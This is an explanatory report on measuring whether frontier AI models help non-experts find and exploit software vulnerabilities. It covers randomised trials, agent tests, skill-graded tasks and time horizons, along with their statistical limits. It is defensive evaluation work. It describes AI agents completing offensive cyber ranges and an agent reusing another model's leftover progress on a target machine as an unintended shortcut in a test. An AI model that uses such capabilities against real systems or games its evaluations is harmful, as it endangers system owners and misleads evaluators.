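# Do frontier AI models help non-experts find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and how can this be measured?

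## What would it mean for AI to give a non-expert uplift?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. Since 2024, researchers have used them to find security flaws in real software. Using such flaws to break into computers has mostly required skill. If an AI model can supply that skill, people who could never have mounted an attack might now manage one. Researchers and governments call that gain "uplift". Whether it exists, and how large it is, depends a good deal on how one defines it.

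### Security and AI terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow, such as reveal another customer's records. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, such as taking control of a machine. Someone can know which line of code contains a vulnerability and still be unable to write an exploit for it.

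Publicly known vulnerabilities usually carry a CVE number, assigned under the CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue them. According to the program's *Terminology*, the number lets people share information about a specific flaw and know that they mean the same one. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, counts 89,749 new records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A CVE number means that somebody reported a flaw, but there may be no exploit for it and no attacks that use it.

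Security professionals also classify vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is unknown to the software's maintainers. An N-day is already public, but only some users have patched it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the period in which unpatched machines remain exposed the "patch gap". They consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because an attacker can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. This matters especially for beginners, because much of the searching that a zero-day would still require has already been done.

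Much of the testing in this field uses capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. A CTF is a practice target with a hidden string of text inside it, and anyone who can produce the string must have broken in. CTFs are legal to attack and easy to score, but somebody designed the target to be breakable, and usually nobody is defending it.

A chat assistant only replies to messages, while an agent is a model that runs tools and takes many steps on its own. It opens files, runs a program, looks at the result and tries something else. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. Two teams can get quite different results from the same model if they use different scaffolds.

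### The stages of an attack

An attack through a software flaw involves roughly six stages:

1. Choosing where to look.
2. Spotting a flaw.
3. Confirming that it is real, usually by triggering it.
4. Judging how severe it is: what an attacker could gain, and on how many machines.
5. Building an exploit.
6. Using the exploit against a live system, with whatever defences and odd settings that system happens to have.

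(Defenders replace the last two with writing a patch and checking that it works.)

Outsiders tend to overlook the choice of which code to examine, which *Needles at Scale* (2026) treats as a problem of its own. Microsoft's Windows contains millions of functions, the small blocks of code that make up software, and an analyst has time to examine perhaps a few hundred of them closely. Researchers still mostly choose by intuition and reputation. AI agents can already find real bugs when given a specific target, so choosing the target becomes the limiting step.

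Authors divide the work differently, which affects what their results mean. The workflow in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) has four steps: understand the target, narrow the scope to certain parts and kinds of flaw, form a hypothesis, and verify it. These all fall within the first three stages above. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on discovering vulnerabilities, validating them, patching them and checking the patches. They count a working exploit as one form of validation but exclude intrusion into other people's systems. Their finding that agents can now discover and validate real vulnerabilities about as reliably as an expert, without human intervention, therefore applies up to stage five but not to stage six.

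Help at one stage may not carry over to the next. Fort, who writes for AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and patching vulnerabilities, reports a small test of this kind in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. In April 2026, Fort gave six models a flawed piece of code and then the repaired version, three times each. Every model flagged the flawed code every time, but only one cleared the repaired code every time, and three flagged it as vulnerable on all three tries. Any of those three could help a beginner spot a possible flaw but would do almost nothing to help confirm it, because they called the code vulnerable whether or not it had been repaired.

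The arithmetic of a sequence makes this worse. Security people call a series of steps that must all succeed an attack chain, and the chance of completing one is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked:

P(whole chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of spotting a certain flaw and, having spotted it, a 2% chance of building an exploit. The beginner's overall chance of success is 0.2%. An AI that raises only the chance of spotting the flaw, to 90%, makes success nine times as likely, but the beginner still fails more than 98% of the time. If the AI also raises the chance of building the exploit to 50%, the overall chance rises to 45%. AI can therefore help a lot with the easy steps while barely changing how often beginners complete an attack. Something similar may have happened in a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND.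 *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each chain.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the outcome with AI minus the outcome without it, for comparable people who have the same time and ordinary internet access. If the outcome is the share of people who complete a task, then:

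uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The conditions in that definition help isolate the effect of AI. If the AI group gets two days and the other group gets one, the difference in their results partly measures the effect of the extra day. It also partly measures programming skill if all the programmers are in the AI group.

The "without AI" condition is hard to define. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of this type. One pointed out that the comparison group always has some technology available, so any uplift figure is relative to that technology. Some studies allow the comparison group basic internet search, and others provide human experts or alternative software. The same AI may give a large uplift over a search engine but little over a knowledgeable colleague. What counts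 as ordinary internet access is also changing, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

Suppose that 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 38% succeed with it. The absolute uplift is 18 percentage points, and the relative uplift is 38 divided by 20, or 1.9 times. If 2% succeed at a harder task without AI and 20% succeed with it, the absolute uplift is still 18 points, but the relative uplift is 10 times.

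The percentage-point increase is the figure to use for estimating how many more attackers there will be. If 1,000 people attempt each task, AI adds 180 successes in both cases. The ratio is more useful for judging whether a security team staffed for the old number of attackers could cope. That number would nearly double on the easier task, from 200 to 380, but increase tenfold on the harder one, from 20 to 200.

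Ratios are also unreliable when the rate without AI is very low. In a group of 50 people, 2% is one person. Without that person, the rate would have been zero and the ratio undefined. A study should report both measures and the raw counts.

The word "uplift" implies improvement, but AI can also hinder a beginner, for example by confidently suggesting an approach that wastes three hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "treatment effect" instead, since that term covers a gain, a loss or no change. It also points out that organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. OpenAI, for example, has applied it to differences between model versions, with no human performance involved. The paper recommends that claims specify the people, the task, the AI access they had, what the comparison group had instead, and the period. A claim such as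 "Model X gives uplift in hacking" omits nearly all of these details.

### Three different claims

Discussions of this subject often slide between three statements:

- **Ability:** a model can do the task.
- **Use:** a non-expert with the model can do the task.
- **Harm:** more damage follows in the world.

A model may be able to produce a working exploit even though non-experts cannot use it to break into software. Suppose a laboratory tests a new model on a practice copy of booking software used by a few thousand dental clinics. The engineers have built a good scaffold and know roughly which part of the program is weak, and the model produces a working exploit in seven runs out of ten. The laboratory then gives fifty accountants the same model in a plain chat window for a day, and none of them gets in. Several receive correct advice but cannot tell it apart from the incorrect advice, and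 a few never get their test machine running.

A year later, a company sells the model as a ready-made agent. Thirty of fifty accountants who use it now break into the practice copy, compared with none of another fifty who have only a search engine. This uplift of 60 percentage points makes the claim about use true. The claim about harm is still false, because break-ins at dental clinics do not rise. The booking company ran the agent on its own code first and shipped a fix to every clinic, and criminals who target dentists were already getting in with stolen passwords.

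Harm can also increase without any uplift for non-experts, if skilled criminals use AI to work faster. So a rise in attacks would not by itself show that AI had helped non-experts.

The public record has the same gaps. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for models) does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks. Lbath and colleagues looked for signs of harm in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. For vulnerabilities listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the typical delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Attacks therefore did not visibly speed up, even though reported vulnerabilities more than doubled. Lbath and colleagues say that defenders may have kept pace, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale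 in ways the list would capture, and that the records cannot distinguish between these explanations.

One of their figures does look like evidence about beginners. In 2026, 70% of the credits for finding vulnerabilities went to people or groups with no earlier credit, up from 51% in 2025, after several years of decline. They read this as a sign that discovery has opened up to finders without an established record. That seems plausible, but a first credit is a poor proxy for a lack of training, because a professional who has spent ten years fixing flaws inside one company would count as a first-time finder. Also, only 43% of the year's records name a finder.

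### Assistance and delegation

A person can use an AI for assistance, doing the work themselves with its advice, or for delegation, where they start the AI and it does the work.

Lbath and colleagues make the distinction more exact with a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. At A0 the AI contributes nothing. At A1 it only gives advice, and the human does all the work. At A2 the human chooses particular steps for the AI to carry out. At A3 the AI plans and runs the whole task, but a human still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck. At A4 it finishes the task on a given target with no intervention, and at A5 it also picks its own targets. A1 and A2 count as assistance, and delegation begins at A3.

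The step from A3 to A4 may be the most important one for a non-expert, because beginners lack the skill to see why an agent is stuck and rescue it. An A4 result may still depend on expert work, since the scale only measures intervention during the task and a specialist may have spent months on the scaffold beforehand.

The RAND trial tested assistance, with participants consulting chatbots from 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later tested delegation by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Anthropic also reports an example of delegation, in which some of its engineers with no formal security training asked its model Claude Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

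A beginner who uses AI as an adviser has to ask a useful question, follow the answer, carry it out and notice when it is wrong. If the AI works as an agent, the beginner instead has to install it, get it to accept the request and recognise whether it succeeded. A study of one mode can therefore easily mislead readers about the other.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is a person without professional training or experience in software security. The term includes Anthropic's engineers, who write software for a living, as well as people who work in unrelated fields, such as florists. "Novice" is narrower and its meaning varies by study, because it refers to the participants whom the researchers placed in their lowest skill group.

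Unskilled attackers, known as "script kiddies", existed long before AI. They rely on malicious code written by more skilled programmers. Sperisen and colleagues argue that an agent can now write such code on demand. Measuring uplift requires comparing a non-expert's chance of success with and without AI. If someone has already published a ready-made exploit, the chance without AI is well above zero, so AI adds less than it seems to. The gain could be large for vulnerabilities with no published exploit, because script kiddies previously had no way to attack them.

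Skill with AI is separate from skill in security. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI tools would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use them. Non-experts in 2025 and 2027 may therefore perform differently with the same model.

Researchers also cannot recruit actual criminals, so they use students, professionals and other stand-ins, whose motives differ from an attacker's. A volunteer may give up after a few errors, while someone who expects to make money from the break-in may keep trying.

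## How can uplift be measured?

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who attempt a task with AI to similar people who attempt it without. Such studies are slow and expensive, so most published evidence comes from tests without beginners, and readers have to judge how much they can infer about beginners from the results. Researchers commonly use five designs.

### Randomised trials

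In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the two groups' success rates. Random assignment spreads talent, patience and prior computing knowledge roughly evenly across the groups, so if the AI group does better by more than luck would explain, the AI caused the difference. Aguirre and colleagues ran such a trial for RAND with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. They sorted participants into skill tiers so that they could estimate uplift for novices separately.

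The result is an average effect of having access to AI. Participants who hardly use the AI they are given normally still count in the AI group, which is reasonable because many would-be attackers would also use it badly. The average applies only to the volunteers, models and tasks in the study.

Trials also tend to be small. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants. Suppose such a trial splits evenly, and the true success rates are 20% without AI and 38% with it. The standard error of the difference is then

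√(0.20 × 0.80 / 55 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 55) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval around an observed uplift of 18 points runs from about 1 point to 35. The trial would find this rather large effect statistically significant only slightly more often than a coin lands heads. Splitting the participants into skill tiers makes the problem worse. "No significant uplift" from a trial of this size is therefore weak evidence that the AI does not help.

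*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 5.2% of novices with AI completed a laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of novices with only the internet. But when the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, more than doubled their chances, or had an effect anywhere in between.

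The measured uplift also depends on what researchers count as success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked non-experts only to write a laboratory plan. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A chatbot can help with planning much more easily than with handling the equipment. Likewise, a hacking trial could find a large uplift if it scored written answers but none if it scored break-ins.

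A trial also tests only the routes to an attack its designers picked. One of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

### Agents given a beginner's prompt

In the second design, researchers give an AI agent the tasks from a human trial, with instructions that a person without security knowledge could have written. They then compare the agent's results with those of the trial's participants. Sperisen and colleagues did this with RAND's challenges, and the agent solved all of them.

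The success rate approximates what a non-expert could get by delegating the whole job. It costs little to measure, and researchers can repeat the test on the day a new model comes out. It also reflects how money can substitute for skill, which a trial of chatbot users misses. An agent's budget is usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated networks by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

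But a researcher plays the part of the beginner, and researchers cannot entirely forget what they know. Sperisen and colleagues report stepping in when a process hung. This was minor help, but a real novice might not have noticed the problem. In their comparison, the human participants also had chatbots from 2025, while the agent ran on models from 2026. The difference in results therefore combines the effect of a better model with the effect of delegating the work to an agent. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to use either the agent or a chat window with the same model.

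Agents also find shortcuts that the testers did not intend. In the RAND re-test, one model used progress that a different model had left on the target machine. That would be a good tactic for an attacker, but it means the test no longer measures what the model that used it can do from scratch.

### Tasks graded by human skill

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them. The four levels are technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year of experience), practitioner, and expert (typically ten years or more). A model attempts each task several times without human help, and AISI reports its average success rate at each level.

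Scores have climbed quickly. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. The best models averaged above 20% by the last quarter of 2024 and about 50% by the third quarter of 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025. About a year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

A score of "50% at apprentice level" means that the model can do half of the apprentice-level tasks alone, using a scaffold that AISI's engineers built. It doesn't measure how much the model would help a beginner, because "apprentice" describes the tasks and no beginners took part in the test. The score also depends on the scaffold. In the *Trends Report*, two weeks of work on a scaffold raised the same model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points.

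Challenges that are harder for humans are also not always harder for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for challenges on real software and hardware, at four levels from Easy to Elite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at similar rates on the Easy (14%), Medium (15%) and Hard (17%) challenges. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, so it did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

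Most graded tasks are capture-the-flag challenges that test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must move from machine to machine. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in a test that AISI reported in April 2026. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.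 It adds that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given reliability. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and AISI applies it to cyber tasks. The model attempts many tasks of known length, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its usual form the curve is

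P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × log₂ t − a))

where a reflects the model's overall strength and b how fast its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which works out at log₂ t = (a − ln 4) / b. For 50% it is simply log₂ t = a / b. The choice of threshold makes a big difference. If b is 0.6, the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% one, for the same model and the same data.

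AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one. The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is dropped. The safety research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, independently found slightly slower growth, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

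These figures already look too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's February trend, and the token cap limited models' performance. AISI's *More compute, more capability* repeats the estimate with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. For models from the preceding year, the trend is about 60% steeper. If that slope is on a logarithmic scale, as an exponential fit implies, each doubling takes about five eighths as long. The 80% horizon of the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14.

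The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful because the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours when AISI published the February estimate. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and few of those had been timed with humans. For nearly two thirds of the tasks in the suite, the "human time" is an expert's estimate.

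Horizons don't measure uplift for non-experts, because all the human times come from experts. A non-expert would need a few years of training to complete a task that takes an expert 14 hours, or would never finish it. However, horizons do show how quickly any measurement of people using AI goes out of date.

### Expert estimates

Experts can also estimate uplift from a model's benchmark scores. Researchers show them the scores and ask, for instance, what share of novices with this model would manage to build a working exploit in a week. The researchers then combine the answers, often stage by stage, into an overall figure. This is the only one of the five designs that can quantify harm, because experts can also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

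The experts' estimate is a forecast, and small errors multiply across the stages of an attack. If the experts overestimate a beginner's chance of success by 20% at each of six stages, their estimate for the whole attack will be about three times too high (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

The best available check on such forecasts comes from biology. OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting in their own specialities. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) made forecasts (METR, 2026). The trial found no significant effect, which surprised most of the forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

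That result comes from a single biology trial and may not carry over to hacking. Laboratory work requires manual skill and physical equipment, whereas an AI agent can carry out a software attack itself because the work happens entirely on a computer. Forecasters who learned from biology to discount benchmark scores could therefore underestimate uplift in hacking. METR sensibly proposes running a thorough trial perhaps twice a year to check the cheaper benchmark tests that developers run on each new model. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, but finding people able to run the trial was harder than finding the money.

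### When a model's score differs from what people achieve with it

Testing a model alone is not enough to measure uplift, because people often get less out of a model than it can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who answered difficult biology questions using several AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were losing some of the models' accuracy, perhaps by asking the wrong questions or overruling correct replies.

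Tests that use an automatic checker can overstate how much a model helps beginners. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a real vulnerability on each attempt, and the checker confirms any success. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a laboratory might well publish that figure. A beginner without the checker gets five confident reports and cannot tell which, if any, is right. If they pick one at random, the chance that it is right is only 20%. The problem is worst when spotting and confirming a flaw. It mostly disappears once there is an exploit to run, because the person can see whether it gives them control of the machine.

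Model-only scores can also understate what a person can do with a model, because the person may supply what the model lacks. For example, a model might complete the first step of a two-step task 90% of the time but the second, noticing that a program has frozen and restarting it, only 10% of the time. A beginner might complete the first step 5% of the time and the second 80%. The model alone would succeed in 9% of attempts and the beginner alone in 4%, but if each did the step they are better at, they would succeed in 72%. Zhang and colleagues make a related point that some tests allow a model only one answer, while real users can go back and forth with several models for hours and correct the plan as they go.

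How closely a beginner's success rate matches the model's own score probably depends on how the beginner uses the AI. The score is likely to overstate how well a beginner would do with only advice from a chatbot. If the beginner hands the whole task to an agent, their success rate should be closer to the model's.

### Threats to validity

Some problems affect nearly all of these designs, and they do not all push in the same direction.

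People in the control group may use AI anyway. A drug company can lock its drug away, but anybody with an internet connection can open a chatbot in another tab. If a share c of the control group does so, and benefits as much as the AI group, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If a quarter of the control group cheats by using AI, a true uplift of 18 points would be measured as 13.5. Paskov and colleagues list remedies that researchers have tried or proposed, including restricted laptops, blocked websites and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from greater confidence among those who got the AI, or resentment among those who did not.

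Paying participants for success would encourage them to persist, but it would also make cheating more tempting. Zhang and colleagues thought that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they earned an hourly wage whatever they scored. But that wage also gave them little reason to persist, which made them even less like real attackers.

Short sessions probably lower the uplift that a study measures. RAND's participants had eight hours, whereas a determined beginner might spend months. Even with eight weeks, not everyone in the biology trial learned to use the AI well. METR notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the AI diagnose a failed experiment. In a longer study, however, participants have more time to share tips across groups, and the developer may change the model partway through. One researcher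 on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse far more requests while the team was still designing the experiment.

Refusals make results from different study designs hard to compare. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three times or more. The trial tested a commercial product with its restrictions in place, while AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy range. Comparing the two results directly therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves have improved.

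By the time a trial is published, the models it tested are old. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. RAND published results in May 2026 for models from 2025. At the rate AISI reported in February, the cyber horizon would have grown three- to fourfold between the start of that trial and its publication. Trials are seldom repeated on newer models because each repeat requires recruiting new participants.

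Practice targets make attacks look easier than they are. As of mid-2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. A clumsy attack that sets off many alerts can succeed there but fail within minutes against a company that is watching its network. A beginner may not know how easily the agent's activity can be detected. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can respond, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

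Finally, a task can be too hard or too easy to show a difference. On RAND's harder challenges, almost everyone failed, with or without AI. This creates a floor effect, where the measured uplift is close to zero whether the AI contributed nothing or took people most of the way to a solution. Scoring the intermediate steps recovers some of the lost information. In the biology trial, this analysis gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped novices get further. Model-only tests now have a ceiling effect, where tasks are too easy. Without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI found success rates so high that it could not calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires some failures.

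The table sets the five designs against the claims about ability, use and harm.

| Design | Ability: the model can do the task | Use: a non-expert with the model can do it | Harm: more damage follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Weak evidence, because a failure may be the user's | Direct evidence, for the people, models and tasks in the trial | None |
| Agent with a beginner's prompt | Direct evidence on the chosen tasks | Partial evidence, because a researcher stands in for the beginner | None |
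| Tasks graded by human skill | Direct evidence, mostly for one skill at a time | None without a separate study of users | None |
| Time horizon | Direct evidence, best used for trends | None, because all the human times come from experts | None |
| Expert estimates | None, because the scores are an input | A forecast that a trial can check | A forecast that is very hard to check |

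## What did the randomised trial with novices find?

AISI commissioned RAND's trial because researchers knew little about how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran it from September 2025 to January 2026 and published the results in May 2026. Chatbots from 2025 seem to have helped novices start an attack, but did not enable them to finish a difficult one. The trial was too small to show whether the chatbots helped novices finish an easy one.

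### How the trial worked

The 157 participants worked on three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a series of questions that led to a complete attack. Half of the participants had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND's headline figures are averages across all five models.

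Sperisen and colleagues report that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. The trial therefore measured the models' help to people who did nearly all of the practical work themselves.

RAND reports separate results for novices and for "technical participants". Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, so not all of them count as non-experts.

### How many people finished

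Access to AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants who did so by 5 points. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift in finishing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant across the skill tiers.

The failures on the harder chains are more informative than they look. Suppose that 40 novices with AI attempt a hard chain and none of them finishes. If each had a chance p of finishing, the chance of seeing no success at all would be

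(1 − p)⁴⁰

which drops below 5% once p is above about 7%. So a result like that would make it very unlikely that more than 7% of such novices could finish the chain in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. With one finisher among the 40, the limit would be about 11%. A group of this size is enough to rule out a large absolute uplift on a hard task.

The trial cannot rule out a large relative uplift. If AI had raised the true success rate from 0.1% to 3%, a thirtyfold increase, a trial with 40 novices would probably still produce one success or none. An increase of that size could matter a great deal for a task that thousands of people might attempt.

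Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without. Among technical participants, the ratio was 1.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they would have been among the slower finishers, and the 2.2 figure would understate how much time AI saved the others.

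### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help with every task in the chain.

Both kinds can produce the same final score. Take an invented chain of five questions. Without AI, half of the novices answer the first question, and 80% of those who reach each later question get past it. The share who finish is

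0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 20%

If AI raises success on the first question to 75% and has no effect afterwards (onboarding uplift), 31% of novices finish the chain. If it instead makes success on each of the five questions about 8% more likely (execution uplift), 31% also finish. The two cases differ in how many novices get past the first question, which is 75% with onboarding uplift but only 54% with execution uplift. RAND could detect this difference because its chains had separate questions. A trial that recorded only completed attacks would have missed it.

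Every step of a chain has to succeed, so onboarding help matters much less when the later steps are hard. This may partly explain why RAND found a gap on its easiest chain and almost none on the others. It also supports RAND's recommendation that future studies concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly produce more successful attacks.

Execution uplift is harder to measure because AI changes who reaches the later questions. Suppose there are 100 novices in each group. Without AI, 30 fairly able novices get past the first question. With AI, 30 similar novices get past it, along with 20 weaker ones. Suppose also that AI raises everyone's chance of success on the second question by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70% for the able novices and from 20% to 30% for the weaker ones. Without AI, 18 of the 30 succeed, which is 60%. With AI, 27 of the 50 succeed, which is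 54%. The AI group looks worse on the second question even though AI improved everyone's chances. Comparing only the people who reached the later questions could therefore hide some execution uplift.

It is also hard to tell whether the motivation part of onboarding would carry over to real attackers. Someone who expects to make money might have kept going without a chatbot's encouragement, and then this part of the gain would disappear. But many people with a passing interest in hacking presumably give up early, and AI could turn some of them into attackers. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers in case this happens.

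### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the AI had no effect. A small trial can easily fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the AI does help.

If RAND's 157 participants had been split evenly by skill tier and by access to AI, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not. This example rounds that to 40 per group and assumes that 50% finish the easiest chain without AI and 68% finish it with AI. The group sizes and completion rates are invented, and only the 18-point gap comes from the trial. The formula used earlier for a trial of 110 people gives a standard error of about 10.8 percentage points for the difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39 points. The interval includes zero, so the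 result is not significant, but it also includes an uplift of 36 points, twice the estimate.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that a conventional significance test can count against the idea of no effect but can never support it. Halsey recommends other tools for arguing for no effect, including the likelihood ratio. In the illustration, the observed gap of 18 points is about four times as likely if the true uplift is 18 points as it is if the true uplift is zero. Four is the highest ratio that any value of the true uplift could give, because 18 points matches the observed gap exactly, so this is fairly weak evidence that AI helped. Many readers would nevertheless take the same result as evidence that it did not.

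The number of participants needed in each group, for an 80% chance of a significant result, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the completion rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. For 50% against 68%, n comes to about 113. RAND's whole trial had about 78 people in each group, counting all the skill tiers. Even if every one of them had been a novice, the chance of detecting a true 18-point uplift would have been about 64%. With 40 novices per group it would have been about 38%.

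Answering other reasonable questions would take far more people, as the table shows for the same invented completion rates. The last row also assumes that AI raises technical participants' completion rate from 70% to 75%.

| What the trial should detect, with 80% power | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| An 18-point uplift for novices | About 113 per group |
| The same uplift, with a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 | About 192 per group |
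| A 9-point uplift for novices | About 477 per group |
| The gap between an 18-point uplift for novices and a 5-point uplift for technical participants | About 400 in each of four groups |

The stricter threshold comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends it for new claims about the effects of AI. The 9-point row matters because repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect, according to evidence cited in the same guidelines. RAND also looked at several chains and tiers, and the largest of several noisy estimates is more likely to be too high than too low. The real effect could therefore be smaller than 18 points as easily as larger.

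The last row does not establish that novices gained more than technical participants. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point difference between the two uplifts would have an interval from about −16 points to +42, which includes zero. Aguirre and colleagues are rightly cautious, saying that the pattern "may be indicative" of AI levelling out differences in skill and calling the evidence limited.

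To show that AI had no important effect, a trial would have to rule out every uplift large enough to matter. Halsey also recommends equivalence tests, which are designed to do this. If anything under 10 percentage points is too small to matter, the usual version of the test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −10 and +10. Even if half of each group finished, making the measured uplift exactly zero, the trial would need at least 136 people per group to pass. With 40 per group, the interval would run from −18 to +18.

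*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests in chemistry and biology, recommends explaining what an uplift study has enough power to show, particularly when the sample is small. This would help with hacking trials too, because a reader who sees "no significant uplift" without the sample size can't tell whether the trial was large enough to detect an effect.

### Meta's study of Llama 3

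In 2024, before RAND's trial, Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B could help people hack. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which had 62 participants, all Meta employees. Half were experienced in offensive security. The other 31 had technical backgrounds but did not meet the criteria for an expert, so the study counted them as novices. All participants had to know how to use a Linux command line, so even the novices had much more technical skill than most people.

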